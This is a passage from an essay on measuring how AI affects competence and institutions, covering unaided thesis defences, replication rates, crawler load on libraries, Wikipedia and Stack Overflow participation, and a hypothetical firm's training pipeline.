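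Koberda would train students to work sometimes independently and sometimes with AI, and would change the thesis and its defence to match. The aim is what Koberda calls *intellectual agency*, which includes choosing worthwhile questions, recognising bad arguments and knowing what one doesn't understand. It also requires technical skill, so someone who only directs an AI wouldn't have it. Koberda says a companion paper by David Glickenstein makes concrete proposals for courses, qualifying examinations and defences. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, shares several of Koberda's starting points.

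Nobody has tested whether such training works better. Departments could find out by staggering its rollout and comparing how well students later defend their theses without AI.

### Measure capacity directly

Many universities already hold an oral defence, but nearly everyone passes, so the result is little use as a measure. Examiners could instead score an unaided defence. They would choose two results from the thesis at random and ask the candidate to explain, without any device, why each holds and what would go wrong if an assumption were dropped. They would then give the candidate an hour to find an error planted in a short, unfamiliar argument. In physics or biology, the candidate could make a small change to the analysis and predict the effect before running it. Alimena suggests a similar exercise, in which trainees modify part of an AI-assisted solution instead of regenerating it.

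Two examiners from other universities should score each candidate separately, so that the department can see how much the scores depend on the examiner. Oral examinations favour confident and fluent speakers, so candidates should have time to prepare notes and, where possible, a choice of language. Detecting a fall of 0.4 standard deviations between two intakes takes about 98 candidates in each. Few departments have that many, so most would have to pool their results.

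To measure knowledge, a funder could check what share of findings hold up when an independent team repeats the work. A rough index is:

sound new findings = papers × share that are not duplicates × share that replicate

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 95% are not duplicates and 60% of those replicate, giving 570 sound findings. If AI raises output by 36% but the two shares fall to 85% and 45%, the field publishes 1,360 papers and has about 520 sound findings. The shares are invented, and AI could just as well raise them by catching mistakes before publication. Counting sound findings also treats them all as equally important, so the count should accompany expert judgement of the best work.

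The funder should choose the papers at random. AI makes it easier to repeat an analysis, so researchers will attempt more replications, and the number of known failures could rise even if research were getting more reliable. Detecting a fall in the replication rate from 60% to 45% takes about 170 papers from each period. A funder could afford to rerun code on existing data for that many papers, but repeating laboratory experiments would be very expensive.

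Replication is of little use for a proof that a computer has already checked. A mathematics department could instead count the people, other than the author, who can explain each of last year's main theorems without notes, well enough for a graduate student to prove a variation. Written explanations should not count, because AI can write those too.

*Years to independence* is the time from starting a doctorate until a researcher can choose, carry out and defend a project without a supervisor. Many funders could approximate it using the date of the first grant a researcher leads, but that date also depends on how much money is available. The first paper written without a supervisor is a worse milestone than it used to be, because a student with AI may reach it earlier without being any more independent. Fields should apply the same standard every year, such as an unaided defence of a project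 the researcher chose. If people reach that standard sooner with AI, that is a real gain in capacity.

The number of people who reach the standard matters as well as how fast they reach it. Suppose a field has 600 independent researchers who each work for 30 years and write one paper a year. It needs 20 new researchers a year to replace those who retire. If it trains only 15 a year, it will eventually shrink to 450. If AI has also raised each person's output by 36%, those 450 will write 612 papers a year, slightly more than the field produced before. A ministry that tracked only publications would not notice that the field had lost a quarter of its researchers, so it should also publish how many researchers become independent each year and how many retire or leave.

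## Assess libraries and shared reference works

Libraries, archives and shared reference works help people become competent long after they leave school. They keep sources so people can check claims decades later, and librarians teach people how to find and judge those sources. Some readers of Wikipedia and public question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow also become contributors. Someone who corrects a date on Wikipedia may have to find a source for it and defend the change to other volunteers, and may later judge other people's corrections.

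Visitor counts miss most of AI's effect on libraries and reference works. They rise when a bot (an automated program) copies a library's whole catalogue, and fall when a reader gets a fact from a chatbot that learned it from the library. Pew Research Center reports that bots viewed Wikipedia pages more than 88 billion times in 2025. Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, puts human views that year at 177 billion across all the projects of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. If 5% of the bot views were counted as human, they would hide a fall of about 2.5% in human views.

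Visits still matter as an early warning. Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, points out that Wikipedia raises money through banners on its pages and recruits editors from its readers, and that volunteers like to know someone reads their work.

### Crawlers that overload collections

AI companies collect training data with bots, programs that follow links and copy what they find. Weinberg's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* describes the GLAM-E Lab's April 2025 survey of online collections. Of the 43 libraries, museums and other organisations that replied, 39 had seen a recent rise in traffic. Twenty-seven of those blamed AI training bots, and another seven thought bots might be contributing. Institutions with a bot problem were more likely to reply, so these figures can't show how common the problem is. Few respondents had tracked bots beforehand, and many noticed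 them only when their collection went offline.

Serving a page to a crawler often costs a site more than serving one to a person. People mostly read the same popular pages, which the site keeps in fast storage. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which the site has to fetch from slower storage. According to Weinberg, the Wikimedia Foundation found that bots accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic.

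Repositories, the online archives where universities keep research papers, have the same problem. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports a survey of 66 repositories by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR), in which more than 90% had encountered aggressive bots. Some institutions responded by blocking all automated access. COAR (2025) warns that this also blocks the indexes and directories that help researchers find papers, so a repository that protects its servers this way can lose readers. *Dealing with AI Bots* (Goldenberg-Hart) relays COAR's announcement that its later work found no "silver bullet".

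The Wikimedia Foundation now blocks billions of bot requests that break its rules. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) describes a more useful target, which is to halve the time the foundation's engineers spend fighting crawlers. Even a small archive can record these hours, which show how much staff time the bots take away from work for readers.

### Requests for sources that don't exist

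Chatbots sometimes invent a convincing reference, with an author, title and date, and people ask a library for it. A librarian can stop looking once a real book turns up, but has to search several catalogues before concluding that a book doesn't exist. Suppose a real reference takes 10 minutes to trace and an invented one takes 40. If the invented share rises from 2% to 10%, the average time per request rises from 10.6 minutes to 13, which is 23% more work for the same number of requests.

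Readers brought librarians garbled references before chatbots existed, so a library needs a baseline from that time, which many could get from old emails. Detecting a rise in untraceable references from 5% to 12% takes about 245 requests from each period. Staff should record whether each reference was correct, garbled or untraceable, and ask where the reader got it. They should also check whether the real sources support what the reader was told, because an AI tool that searches the web may link to a real document that says something else.

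### What AI adds to a collection

Scanned parish registers can't be searched by name until someone transcribes them. AI can transcribe thousands of pages, which lets a family historian search them in seconds. The archive should measure the transcription's error rate, because even a low rate can make searches miss many names. If 2% of letters are wrong and the errors are independent, a search for an eight-letter surname will find 0.98⁸, or 85%, of its appearances. If 5% are wrong, it will find only 66%. In practice, errors cluster on faded pages, so the archive should also test the search with names it already knows are in the registers.

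Volunteers used to learn to read old handwriting by transcribing it. Correcting an AI draft could teach them faster, since they can compare it with their own reading, but they might instead approve whatever looks plausible. To test this, an archive could randomly assign new volunteers to transcribe from scratch or correct AI drafts, then have both groups transcribe an unfamiliar page without AI.

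AI can also improve catalogue search by matching meanings instead of exact words, so a search for "women doctors" finds a diary catalogued under "lady physicians". This may widen what people read, as it seems to have done for researchers who reached arXiv through Bing. A library can test a new search tool by having specialists list relevant items on several subjects, then counting how many of those items appear in the first 20 results.

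AI translation could help readers whose languages have few reference works. Henner notes that Hindi Wikipedia has 160,000 articles for 600 million speakers, and Swahili Wikipedia has 80,000 for 100 million. AI could quickly produce many more articles, but a fluent speaker still has to find the mistakes. An evaluator should therefore count only the articles that a fluent speaker has checked.

A test without AI would often be unsuitable for disabled readers. Taking away software that describes photographs to a blind researcher, for example, removes access to the photographs and doesn't measure the researcher's skill. The library should instead ask whether disabled readers can finish the same research tasks as other readers, how long they take and how often they need help from staff.

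### How much has AI reduced visits to Wikipedia?

*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no significant fall in Wikipedia page views in 11 of 12 languages after ChatGPT's release. But in October 2025, according to Pew, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The Foundation blamed generative AI and AI search summaries.

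Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, isolated the effect of one product. In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the search results, to everyone in the United States. It didn't do the same in Germany or France until 2025. The researchers compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles. Average monthly visits from search engines fell from 4,222 to 3,559 per English article and from 624.5 to 556.8 per German one. The extra loss in English was:

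1 − (3,559 / 4,222) / (556.8 / 624.5) = 0.0545

AI Overviews reduced search visits to English Wikipedia by about 5.5%, or 100 million visits a month. The comparison with French articles gave an estimate of 4.8%. Search visits to English Wikipedia fell by almost 16% in total, so attributing the whole fall to AI Overviews would make their effect look nearly three times as large as it was.

About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If AI Overviews affected only American readers, those readers' search visits must have fallen by about 14%. The estimate also leaves out any readers who switched to chatbots, because such a switch would have reduced visits in all three languages. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's measure of search visits.

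### Stack Overflow lost many more questions

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Posts about the most widely used programming languages fell the most, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that new questions fell by 76%, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. It concludes that AI accelerated the decline but was not the only cause.

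The questions that disappeared were mostly easy ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Because the total was shrinking, the number of advanced questions also fell if the total dropped by more than 72% (1 − 15 / 54). Questions on the site as a whole had already fallen by more than that by the end of 2024, so programmers are probably asking each other fewer hard questions as well as fewer easy ones.

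A good answer from a chatbot meets the asker's immediate need and spares experts from repeating the same explanation, but it stays private, so the next person can't find or correct it. Askers may also have less reason to come back and answer other people's questions. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) found that the number of Stack Overflow askers who also answered questions fell from 7,308 to 3,413 after ChatGPT's release. Of the original group, 4,506 stopped answering and 2,802 continued, while only 611 other askers began. Some would have stopped anyway, so estimating ChatGPT's effect requires a comparison with turnover before its release.

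Other communities have declined less. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in Reddit posts asking for information, but it cites another study that found an 8.3% fall in Reddit's advice communities. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite evidence that AI Overviews increased commenting on Reddit, perhaps because they often link to the site. AI answers can apparently send people to a community as well as keep them away.

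### The contributor problem

The worry about shared sources is that AI could weaken the communities it learns from:

1. AI answers questions using a shared source, so fewer people visit it.
2. Fewer visitors become contributors.
3. Experienced contributors leave without enough people to replace them.
4. The source goes out of date, and AI answers based on it get worse.

Researchers have measured the first step for Wikipedia, and the 5.5% estimate is good evidence that it happens.

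It is less certain how many editors Wikipedia loses when AI diverts its readers. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links Wikipedia's readership to its number of contributors, but that link doesn't show the size of the loss. The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 estimates that Wikipedia has 1.5 billion readers a month and 273,000 editors, or about one editor for every 5,500 readers. The readers whom AI diverts may be less likely than most readers to edit, because many of them wanted a single fact.

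The fall in visits also explains only a small part of the fall in newcomers. Henner reports that new registrations fell by 36%, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while page views fell by 9%, so registrations per page view fell by about 30%. Newcomer numbers were also falling before ChatGPT appeared. Foundation staff report in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate Contributor metrics growth in Wikidata (and Commons)* (2025) that the number of new active editors began to decline in 2021 and was 20% lower in 2024 than in 2019. An evaluator could test the second step directly by repeating the comparison between English and German articles, counting people's first edits instead of visits.

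*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) comes close to such a test. It compared new articles that resembled ChatGPT's output with new articles that didn't. After ChatGPT's release, edits to the similar articles hardly changed, while edits to the dissimilar ones rose. AI may have kept edits from rising where it could already answer readers' questions, or something else may have drawn editors to the dissimilar articles.

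Signs of the third step also appeared long before AI. Reeves and colleagues found that edits to English Wikipedia peaked around 2007 and that the number of people who edit articles each month has since fallen by 69%. The most active 1% now do a growing share of the work in most areas. Only 0.8% of active editors take part in discussions about Wikipedia's rules, down from 7%. ChatGPT's release coincided with an immediate drop in work on rules and policies relative to article editing, but the researchers found no lasting change in the trend. Because article editing was their baseline, they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had affected it.

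A shortage of newcomers takes years to show, as it does in a profession. If a site starts with 1,000 experienced editors and each year loses 10% of them but gains only 80, it will still have 918 after five years.

The evidence so far counts against the first part of the fourth step, at least for Wikipedia. Henner says its quality has never been better and total edits have risen by 37% since 2016. People also still bring new subjects to Stack Overflow, where Han and colleagues found that questions about OpenAI's API rose from 0.008% to 0.150% of the accumulated total. An evaluator could detect ageing by sampling articles at random each year and checking how many facts are out of date and how many citations still lead to a source that supports the claim.

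AI could also bring in contributors. Reeves and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots make it easier for newcomers to start editing but raise the standard others expect of them. In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors decided to block AI-generated content. The rule may make newcomers do the work that teaches them to edit, or it may discourage people who would have learned with AI's help. Comparing how many newcomers stay on English Wikipedia and on editions without such a rule would give some indication of which is happening.

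### What to record

| Indicator | How to calculate it | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Sources found | Requests traced to a real source ÷ requests that name a source | Staff may count a garbled reference as an invented one |
| Contributors who stay | Newcomers still contributing a year after their first edit or answer, as a number and a share | A change in the method of counting |
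| Cost of crawlers | Staff hours a month spent blocking bots and repairing outages | Blocking may also keep out readers and indexes |
| Checking a claim | Share of claims that patrons judge correctly and support with a source, without AI | Some claims are much easier to check than others |

Measuring contributor retention requires both the number and the share of contributors who stay, because one can rise while the other falls, as with completion rates in a trade. The Wikipedia Community Health Dashboards (Denina, Aliprandi and colleagues, 2026) update measures of this kind every month for every language edition.

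Evaluators should also apply the same method to every year's data. Wikimedia Foundation staff report in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Monitor and investigate movement trends* that rewriting a database query lowered the apparent number of newcomers who stayed on two projects by 10–20%. Evaluators should also check which projects are growing. In July 2025, the Foundation's projects had 2,113 more new active editors than a year earlier, but Wikidata, a database, and Commons, a collection of images and other media, accounted for the whole increase.

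Unlike attendance figures and satisfaction forms, the last indicator can show whether a library's AI classes work. If a class has more applicants than places, the library can choose the first group by lottery and compare them with those still waiting. Three months later, it gives both groups ten claims, half of them true, and asks them to find a source that settles each one. People who guess will get about five right, so an answer should count only if the source supports it. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, so patrons should take the test on computers that block those answers, or use only the library's own databases. Detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation takes about 63 people in each group, which several branches could recruit together.

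## Combine the results into a judgement

The results of an evaluation often conflict. A hypothetical software firm's staff use AI to save 15% of their working hours, so each hour produces about 18% more (1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18). Its experienced developers do as well as before on a test without AI, but the firm now hires four beginners a year instead of eight. An evaluator could call this firm stronger or weaker, depending on how they combine these results and how many years ahead they look.

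### A single score

The quickest method is to take an average. Suppose each measure starts at 100, and the firm now scores 118 for output per hour, 100 for unassisted competence and 50 for hiring beginners. With equal weights, the average is 89. If the evaluator gives output 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each, the average is 101. The evaluator's choice of weights therefore determines whether the firm appears to have got worse or slightly better.

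The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) treats all weights as value judgements, including equal ones, and warns that using two measures of nearly the same thing can count it twice. An average also lets a gain in one measure make up for a loss in another. Multiplying the measures instead of adding them (a weighted geometric mean) penalises low values more, and would lower the firm's score from 101 to 96. But a large enough gain in output would still cancel out the loss of beginners.

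The best argument for a single score is that people use it. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes 31 indicators to complement gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. The group also wanted a headline figure to publish beside GDP, but its members couldn't agree on one. In September, governments were still divided over whether to have no headline number, a few or just one (United Nations, 2026). Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed the reactions and found broad support for the indicators, but also concern that governments would struggle to act on 31 of them and would keep relying on GDP because it is simple. An evaluator with six measures can fit them on one page, so there is less need for a single score.

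### Minimums that no gain can offset

Some losses should count no matter how large the gains are elsewhere. Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, used to give each school an overall grade such as "good" or "requires improvement". The government ended this in September 2024 because it wasn't working for parents or schools, according to Education Hub's *Removal of Ofsted single word judgements* (2024). Ofsted now grades areas such as achievement and attendance separately, on a five-point scale. It also judges whether a school has met its duty to keep children safe, and excellent teaching can't make up for failing that duty.

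According to the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting*, medical examiners tend to favour rules that require candidates to reach a high enough total and meet certain minimum conditions.

Every extra minimum, like every extra measure, raises the chance of a false alarm, so evaluators should set minimums only where a loss would be serious and hard to reverse. They should treat a result as clearly below a minimum only if its whole confidence interval falls below that minimum.

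### From a table to a verdict

A table keeps the results separate, so that readers can see each gain and loss. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP asks countries to publish each indicator with its trend, source, date and known weaknesses. Three years after the invented firm cut its hiring, its table might look like this, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Measure | Before AI | Year 3 | Minimum | Known weakness |
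|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 100 | 118 (110 to 126) | None | Staff timed their own work |
| Seniors' average score without AI | 70 | 70 (67 to 73) | 65 | The test covers only common faults |
| Number of seniors | 42.5 | 42.5 | 30 | Nobody hired since the cut has qualified |
| Beginners hired per year | 8 | 4 | None | The number doesn't show how well they learn |

The drawback of a table is that a manager who likes the tool can quote only the first row. To prevent this, the evaluator can decide in advance how to reach a verdict, and apply these rules in order:

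1. If any measure is clearly below its minimum, the institution has *eroded*, whatever else has improved.
2. If a measure might be below its minimum, or if a serious effect has not had time to appear, the verdict is *not yet known*.
3. If there are both gains and losses large enough to matter, the verdict is *mixed*.
4. If the institution has become better at forming, certifying, correcting or passing on competence, and nothing has become worse by enough to matter, AI has *strengthened* it. Task uplift alone is not enough.

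If none of these applies, the institution has changed little, and its managers can judge the tool by its price and the time it saves. The gains and losses in these rules are differences from what would have happened without AI, so the evaluator still needs a comparison group or an earlier trend.

The firm's verdict in year 3 is "not yet known". Output has risen and the seniors have kept their skill, but the smaller intake hasn't had time to affect the number of seniors.

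Fan thinks results will most likely vary with the task, the user's expertise and who does the thinking. If so, many verdicts will be mixed, and the evaluator should list who gained and who lost. A school might then keep a tool for its older students and withdraw it from beginners.

### The invented firm over twenty years

The firm starts with 42.5 seniors (one works half-time), and 10% of them leave each year. Training takes six years, and 10% of trainees also leave each year. Of eight beginners, 8 × 0.9⁶, or about 4.25, become seniors, which is just enough to replace the 4.25 seniors who leave. If hiring and leaving rates stay the same, the number of seniors eventually settles at:

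seniors = beginners hired per year × 0.9^(years of training) / 0.1

After the firm halves its intake, the number of seniors stays the same for six years, because everyone who qualifies in that time joined before the cut. After that, only about 2.1 people qualify each year, and the number of seniors gradually falls towards 21. If AI also shortened training for new recruits to four years, the number would approach 26 instead.

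| Years after the cut | Seniors if training takes 6 years | Seniors if training takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42.5 | 47 |
| 10 | 35 | 40 |
| 15 | 29 | 34 |
| 20 | 26 | 31 |
| Eventually | 21 | 26 |

The firm's accounts look excellent in year 6. It has 19 fewer trainees to pay, and if a trainee does half as much work as a senior, AI makes up almost exactly for their work. The firm also has more seniors than before, because the last people on the old six-year programme and the first on the new four-year one qualify at the same time. The number of seniors doesn't fall below 42.5 until year 9.

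National figures can look just as healthy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. Many of these workers will have gained that knowledge before AI arrived, so the rise doesn't show that newer workers are gaining it too.

The firm could need fewer seniors if AI makes each one more productive. With four-year training, each of the remaining 26 seniors must eventually produce about 1.6 times as much as before (42.5 / 26.2) to keep their total output constant. With six-year training, each of the remaining 21 must produce twice as much. The 15% saving in hours raises output per senior by a factor of only 1.18, which makes up for the missing seniors until about year 10 if training takes six years. To maintain output in the long run, AI would have to save 38% of hours with four-year training and 50%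 with six-year training. AI is improving fast enough that it may well reach those savings before the firm runs short of seniors.

But higher output per senior doesn't help when the AI fails and clients' systems still need repair. Suppose the firm needs 30 people who can do this work without AI. With six-year training, the firm falls below 30 in year 15. An evaluator who looks ten years ahead would call the case mixed, because output per hour is higher and the firm has fewer seniors but still enough. The same evaluator would call it eroded when looking twenty years ahead. If the firm needed only 20 such people, the evaluator would call the case mixed over both periods.

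With four-year training, the firm keeps more than 30 seniors until year 23. If it had kept hiring eight beginners a year, the faster training would eventually have given it 52 seniors. As long as those seniors were as skilled as earlier ones, AI would have strengthened the firm.

The seniors must also keep their skills. If only 80% of them could pass the test without AI, the firm with six-year training would have fewer than 30 capable people by year 9.

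Waiting until the shortage appears would be a mistake, because new recruits need six years to qualify. To stay above 30 seniors, the firm has to start hiring eight beginners a year again by year 8, when it still has 38 seniors. With a minimum for hiring, the firm could have seen the problem much earlier. Keeping 30 seniors takes 30 × 0.1 / 0.9⁶, or about 5.6 beginners a year, so the firm could safely have cut its intake from eight to six but not to four.

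These figures are forecasts, so the evaluator should vary the assumptions to see whether the verdict changes, as the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* recommends. The firm would end up with about 27 seniors if 8% left each year instead of 10%, and about 18 if 12% left. Both are below 30, so the long-run verdict is the same at either rate. The calculation leaves out who pays for training and whether skill declines between generations, which the Garicano–Rayo and Ide models cover.

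The firm could easily keep 30 seniors by hiring about one a year from its rivals, as long as they keep training beginners. Lovett estimates that if organisations began cutting entry-level jobs in 2023, a shortage of experienced workers would not appear until 2030–2045. Lovett labels such predictions separately from measured findings. The evaluator could do the same by reporting "not yet known" in year 3 and adding, as a prediction, that the firm is on course to fall below its minimum in year 15.

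### How evaluations go wrong

People may change their behaviour to improve a number without improving what it measures. Amazon ranked employees by how much they used AI. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a report that some ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI every week (heise online, *Too much tokenmaxxing?*). It later closed the leaderboard, saying the leaderboard had achieved its purpose, but 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* reports that several employees suspected the cheating and the cost were the real reasons. One employee admitted cheating after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

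Measures of competence are just as easy to game. A firm that must hire eight beginners a year could have them do nothing but approve AI output. Outsiders should therefore set and mark the tests and change the questions every year, and employers shouldn't tie managers' bonuses to the results.

Who **volunteers** can also distort a result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. When it began a second experiment that August, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI (METR, 2026). Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who took part in both experiments were about 18% faster with AI in the second, although the true effect could have been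 anywhere from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the real gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing.

If the heaviest AI users refuse to take a test of competence, the results could instead hide a loss, so the evaluator should report how many people refused. If 80% of staff take the test and 90% of those pass, the share of all staff who could pass is between 72% (if everyone who refused would fail) and 92% (if they would all pass). METR suggests shorter, better-paid experiments to persuade more people to take part.

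The tool may also change during the study. Throughout 2025, more developers started using AI agents, which can work alone while the developer does something else. Some developers told METR that this made it hard to report how long a task took. Evaluators should record which version people used and when it changed. One advantage of a test without AI is that it can stay the same even when the tool changes.

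**Stopping too early** would be an easy mistake at the invented firm. A five-year study would show no loss among its seniors, and if training took four years, it would even show a gain. A study should last longer than the training, or at least count the beginners.

Some declines began before AI. Suppose the firm's intake had already been falling by one beginner every two years. Four years after AI arrived, it would have been down to six anyway, so AI would explain only about two of the four missing beginners. An evaluator who ignored the earlier trend would blame AI for all four. The same mistake is easy to make with Wikipedia, where the number of editors began falling long before ChatGPT.

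Evaluators should also compare what people actually got before AI with what they actually get now. At the firm, 47% of trainees left without qualifying before AI. If they had all qualified, it would have had 80 seniors, and an evaluator who used 80 as the standard would find almost half of them missing before the firm had bought any AI. The opposite mistake is to compare a real training programme, with its tired supervisors and missed meetings, to an AI tutor as its seller describes it.

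### Who should collect and publish the data

Nobody has all the data, and most of those who hold some of it have a reason to keep part of it private.

| Who | What they can record | What they may want to hide |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | How people use each version of a tool | Evidence that heavy users learn less |
| Employers | Hiring, time to independence and work done without AI | Cuts in training, or staff who can't cope alone |
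| Schools and universities | Supervised and unsupervised scores | Signs that their grades mean less than before |
| Professional bodies | New entrants, retirements and exam results | A fall in their own standards |
| Statistical agencies | Jobs and pay by age and occupation | Usually little, unless the government wants good news |

A professional body might also exaggerate a decline if stricter entry rules would protect its members from competition. Statistical agencies have the least to gain from a particular answer, but they can be slow. The UN group found that several of its proposed indicators appear two to four years late. An agency could add a question to its existing survey of workers, such as how many hours an experienced colleague spent going through their work with them last month.

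Lovett suggests combining payroll records with licensing databases, certification exams and reviews of finished work. Evaluators could start with software, financial analysis and legal research, which Lovett considers more vulnerable than medicine or engineering. In the first three fields, AI can take over more of beginners' work, and fewer rules require supervised practice.

Some public indicators already exist. In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its AI Economic Indicators, a set of three dashboards. According to MeriTalk SLG's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab launches AI Economic Indicators platform*, the Canaries Dashboard tracks employment, the Takeoff Tracker assesses whether AI is transforming the economy, and the Adoption Monitor measures how many workers and firms use AI. The National Student Clearinghouse publishes enrolment figures, and the Wikipedia Community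 Health Dashboards show how many editors stay.

The Canaries Dashboard is a good model for getting data out of private companies. Richardson explains in *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications* that it uses anonymized payroll records that ADP shares with Stanford. It covers about 25,000 firms, which Richardson and the Stanford team say don't represent the whole country. The figures include only firms with five years of records, so a new company that hired many beginners would not appear. None of these public indicators measures what people can do without AI.

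Professional bodies or regulators could fill part of that gap by asking every large employer for the same few numbers each year: how many beginners it hired, how many qualified, how many left and how many people passed a test without AI. They should publish totals for the profession and let outside auditors check a sample of employers. Ranking individual firms would give them the same reason to cheat that Amazon's employees had, and would put those that reported honestly at a disadvantage.

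Whoever publishes the figures should keep the definitions the same for many years. Ofsted warns parents that they can't compare its new grades with the old ones, so researchers using inspection grades to study AI in English schools have lost the earlier baseline. When a definition has to change, the publisher should calculate the figures under both the old and new definitions for at least a year.
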